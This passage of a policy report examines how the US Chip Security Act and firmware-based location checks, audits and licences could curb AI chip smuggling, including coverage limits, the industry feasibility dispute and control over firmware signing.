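The other limit on coverage is that many AI chips come from manufacturers other than NVIDIA. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. NVIDIA made about half of them, accounting for over 66 per cent of their total computing power. If NVIDIA's share stayed at 66 per cent, the 77 per cent coverage of its stock in the combined example would amount to only about 51 per cent of the world's computing power. Even covering all of NVIDIA's chips would leave out about a third of the world's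 computing power.

Google has the largest share of that third. At the end of 2025, its TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s, and most of the TPUs were in Google's own data centres. A regulator could deal with one company that knows where its chips are, although this will become harder as Google sells more TPUs to customers such as Anthropic.

Huawei has no obvious reason to add a safeguard designed to enforce American export rules. Its chips were only about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, but within China it has overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. If strict safeguards led Chinese buyers to choose Huawei over NVIDIA, coverage in China would fall even if every new NVIDIA chip had the safeguard.

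## What laws require and what manufacturers and owners accept

A firmware safeguard takes effect only if the manufacturer signs it and the owner installs it. Neither has much commercial reason to do so when the purpose is to catch smugglers, so adoption depends largely on what governments require. The most advanced proposal in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show that their AI chips have not ended up in countries such as China.

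### Where the bill stands

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, with Democrats among the co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding several chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

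A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters, 2026). *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in the negotiated defence bill. As of 9 December the defence bill was not yet law. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day, and both chambers still had to vote.

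Neither report gives the deadlines or accepted mechanisms in the negotiated version, so the earlier texts are only a guide to what Congress may pass.

### What would count as a safeguard

The May 2025 text would have given the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, 180 days to require a mechanism that verifies location on every covered chip before export. Later versions allowed more time and gave the department more discretion. The table compares the May text with the committee version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), and with the June amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

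| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
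| If the study supports them | Commerce must require them within 2 more years | Commerce may require them within 2 more years | Commerce may require them within 2 more years |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Commerce may require them |

If the June wording became law at the end of 2026, the first requirement could arrive as late as the end of 2027, and any stronger requirement as late as the end of 2030. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, thinks this is far too slow but notes that Commerce could act well before the deadlines.

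The bigger change may be in what counts as a mechanism. A July 2025 draft introduced a list of examples, and the June amendment has a similar one:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular written assurances that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
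- delay-based location verification, using software or firmware;
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

A person, not a chip, signs the written assurances that the bill calls "attestations". Only the location check necessarily involves the chip. The amendment lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company, so it could accept written assurances from an American cloud company with data centres in Europe, demand location checks from a little-known reseller in South-East Asia, and require audits elsewhere. That would be a sensible way to focus on the riskiest buyers. This flexibility also means that the Act could take full effect without anyone writing new firmware.

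Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The Malaysian shell company that CNAS described fooled inspectors this way. Daily location checks would leave much shorter gaps than annual audits.

The amendment would do little to lead to new hardware. It limits the first requirement to techniques feasible when the law takes effect, and does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Tamper-resistant designs could come only after the later study, which must examine ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale.

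### Chips already abroad

All three versions apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or use within a foreign country. An H100 that stays with its owner in a Malaysian data centre, doing the same kind of work, would therefore not need a mechanism. If the owner sold it to another Malaysian company, the requirement would apply.

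This gives Commerce some influence over the second-hand market, but second-hand chips are a small part of the installed stock. The June amendment also exempts every chip in the United States, and Commerce can enforce very little in China. Other countries have roughly 18 per cent of AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimates, and the requirement would apply to the chips already there only when they changed hands.

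The longer deadline matters more because the stock of chips outside the United States could grow further before it arrives. If that stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the worldwide rate, it would be about 1.6 times its present size after 180 days and 2.6 times after a year. None of those chips would need a mechanism until someone moved or resold them.

Commerce would also have a weaker power over older chips. It could verify the location of any covered chip that "has been exported", which on a plain reading includes chips sold before the law. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Commerce would not have to do either, but Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify compliance with a future treaty.

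A location check also does not prevent customers in another country from using a chip remotely. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that passed every check. According to Chris McGuire, a former White House official whom Shepardson and Freifeld interviewed, the defence bill would separately make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

### Kill switches

The May 2025 text directed Commerce to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work, which could have included disabling them remotely, though it did not mention kill switches. The July draft added a clause stating that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The June amendment keeps this clause but does not include the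 study.

The clause limits what the Act requires but does not forbid building a kill switch. It clearly covers offline licensing, though, because a chip with Petrie's firmware stops when its licence runs out. RAND's milder version, which only slows the chip, would still hinder it. Under the June wording, a failed location check could therefore lead to an investigation but would leave the chip running.

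Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip can connect.

### The dispute over feasibility

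The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that NVIDIA representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. He recalled that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

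The evidence for this conversation is thin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said the representatives "never put anything in writing", and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his description. Foster also wants the bill to pass. Still, his account fits what NVIDIA has done. The company demonstrated location software privately in 2025, and its H100 can already sign the replies that a location check needs.

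The two positions are also less contradictory than they look, because an engineer can be confident of building a location check while a trade association doubts that it would work reliably for every customer under a legal deadline. It is partly fair to call these checks untested, since nobody has yet tried them against a determined smuggler. Calling a law infeasible is much harder to defend when it accepts audits and written assurances as alternatives.

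Under the June amendment, this argument would continue after the law passed. Commerce would have 210 days to consult industry and recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective, and it could require only what those recommendations supported. If chip companies persuaded it that location checks were not ready, it could choose audits instead. A written technical statement from NVIDIA would therefore be far more useful than Foster's recollection.

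NVIDIA has stopped disputing that its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips.

### Objections to a required safeguard

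One objection is that a safeguard could give attackers a new way in. The drafts address this by requiring Commerce to study whether each stronger mechanism would introduce vulnerabilities. The July 2025 draft also did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June amendment weakened this to "meaningfully undermine".

The danger depends on the safeguard. A location check would add some risk because it needs a relay program and a small opening in the firewall, but the program would not need permission to change the chip or read the customer's work. A licence is more dangerous because a fault in it could stop a whole data centre. A spy who stole Commerce's proposed record of chips would learn where the world's largest AI data centres are and who uses them. Landmark servers could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a chip is inside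 its permitted region.

Foreign buyers may also stop trusting American chips. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had any. A publicly documented location check is not a backdoor, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that it did nothing else, because NVIDIA's firmware is proprietary. Whatever the firmware does, China's government may have reasons to encourage suspicion, such as helping Huawei. Independent inspection of the code would probably reassure buyers in Europe or the Gulf more than buyers in China.

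The remaining worry is that buyers will choose other manufacturers. Supporters answer that the alternatives are much worse. FDD Action (2026), which campaigned for the bill, quotes McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. With a fivefold gap, a buyer who wanted to avoid a location check would need five Huawei chips for each American one, plus the space and networking to use them.

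That comparison comes from an advocate and covers single chips, not price or availability. It is also less relevant in China, because McGuire says the defence bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips there for 18 months. Chinese companies could not then legally buy the best American chips, with or without a safeguard. The reply is stronger for countries where both manufacturers can sell freely, at least while the gap lasts.

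Under the June amendment, Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year and could waive any of the requirements. It would first have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had not solved the problem. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before a waiver. A waiver would help manufacturers keep their customers, but it could also remove the safeguard in the markets where buyers disliked it most.

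### Who controls the update channel

Every safeguard delivered by firmware gives power to whoever signs the firmware, which for chips already sold is the manufacturer. NVIDIA can block any safeguard by refusing to sign it, and only NVIDIA, or a thief with its signing key, can sign a version that removes one. The US government could also order NVIDIA to sign an update that a foreign customer would not want, perhaps for that customer's chips alone.

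Owners currently have some protection because they decide whether to install an update. If the US government pressed NVIDIA to release firmware that disabled chips in a particular country, owners there could keep the old version. An expiring licence would remove this protection, since a chip would stop working unless its owner obtained a new licence and any update that came with it. That makes licences effective against smugglers, but it would also let the regulator shut down a lawful foreign data centre during a trade dispute by not renewing its licences.

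Shared approval, as in the flexHEG designs, would make such abuse harder. If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* organisations, a harmful update can go out only if at least *k* of them cooperate or lose control of their keys. But *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block any update by refusing to sign.

| Organisations | Signatures needed | Needed to approve a harmful update | Needed to block a good one |
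|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Requiring every organisation to approve an update is the best protection against abuse, but it lets any one of them hold up an urgent security fix. Requiring approval from three out of five might be a reasonable compromise for a commercial system. Rival governments would probably insist on a veto over new restrictions, as in Aarne and Petrie's treaty design, but might let security fixes through with fewer approvals.

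Adding shared approval to existing chips would be difficult. New firmware could require several signatures before accepting the next version, but the root of trust would still accept NVIDIA's key alone. NVIDIA could sign another version without the extra check, and the chip would start with it. A better method would split NVIDIA's private key among several organisations, which would have to work together to produce one ordinary signature. The chip would not need to change. However, NVIDIA would already have held the whole key, and the other organisations could not be sure that it had deleted every copy.

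A public record of firmware releases would be easier to set up. NVIDIA would publish the hash of every version it signed, and owners would compare it with the hash of their copy before installing. This would make it difficult to send a harmful update to a single customer in secret, but it would not prevent harmful updates altogether.

### Reasons for an owner to update

A government could require owners to install a safeguard, which would work best inside its own borders, where it can inspect data centres and fine companies. The Chip Security Act instead works through exports, and the June amendment does not apply to American data centres. A violation would count as a breach of existing export control law, which can bring civil or criminal penalties. Those penalties should worry a reseller who wants to stay in business, but they would add little to the risk that a smuggler already takes.

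Enforcement would also need staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee version of the bill, Commerce would need 10 more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. If they also had to follow up on a register of a million chips, and 1 per cent of the chips were not reporting, each employee would have 1,000 cases. The estimate mostly leaves out what exporters would spend on the mechanisms, because the office does not count new export licence conditions as mandates.

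Making future sales conditional on updates may put more pressure on owners. Most large owners want the next generation of chips, so Commerce or NVIDIA could refuse to supply a company until it had updated its older ones. Attestation reports could prove that H100s had been updated, but A100s lack attestation, so the seller would need an audit. This would affect the companies whose purchases are growing fastest, but not one that had stopped buying. A dishonest company could also declare only some of its chips and update only those.

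NVIDIA could make the update a condition of its warranty, as Petrie suggests. Owners of large clusters would care about this, since AI chips fail often enough to interrupt long training runs. But warranties expire, so the condition would matter least to owners of the oldest chips. It would also give smugglers little reason to update, since they are unlikely to send broken chips back to NVIDIA.

Governments could also reward owners for cooperating. The July 2025 draft suggested faster processing of export licences for chips with stronger mechanisms. Under the June amendment, Commerce is to recommend whether exporters could sell such chips to more countries. Both rewards depend on the mechanisms in the chip being exported, so neither gives owners a reason to update chips already in data centres. Commerce could change that by offering faster approval to any buyer that had updated all its existing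 chips.

Finally, a manufacturer could bundle the safeguard with something that owners want. For the H100, NVIDIA could include a safeguard in the driver that supports new AI software. Someone with smuggled chips might install that driver to run the latest programs, and the operator of an offline data centre could carry it in on a drive. But owners could stay on an old driver, as some cryptocurrency miners did.

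| Lever | Lawful chips kept offline | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to update | Yes, if inspectors can visit | Only after someone finds them |
| Condition on future purchases | Yes, if the owner wants more chips | Only if the holder also buys openly |
| Warranty terms | Until the warranty ends | Almost never |
| Easier export approval | Yes, if it rewards updates to old chips | No |
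| Safeguard inside a useful driver | Yes, when the operator installs the driver | Sometimes |

Offline chips are easier to deal with than smuggled ones. Their owners can install updates from a drive and prove compliance through audits, which the Chip Security Act accepts. For smuggled chips, only a driver update has much chance of reaching the holder without an investigation first. A location check installed this way would work only if the holder let the chip respond, whereas a licence could stop the chip even if it never went online. The June amendment does not require any mechanism that could stop a chip in this way.
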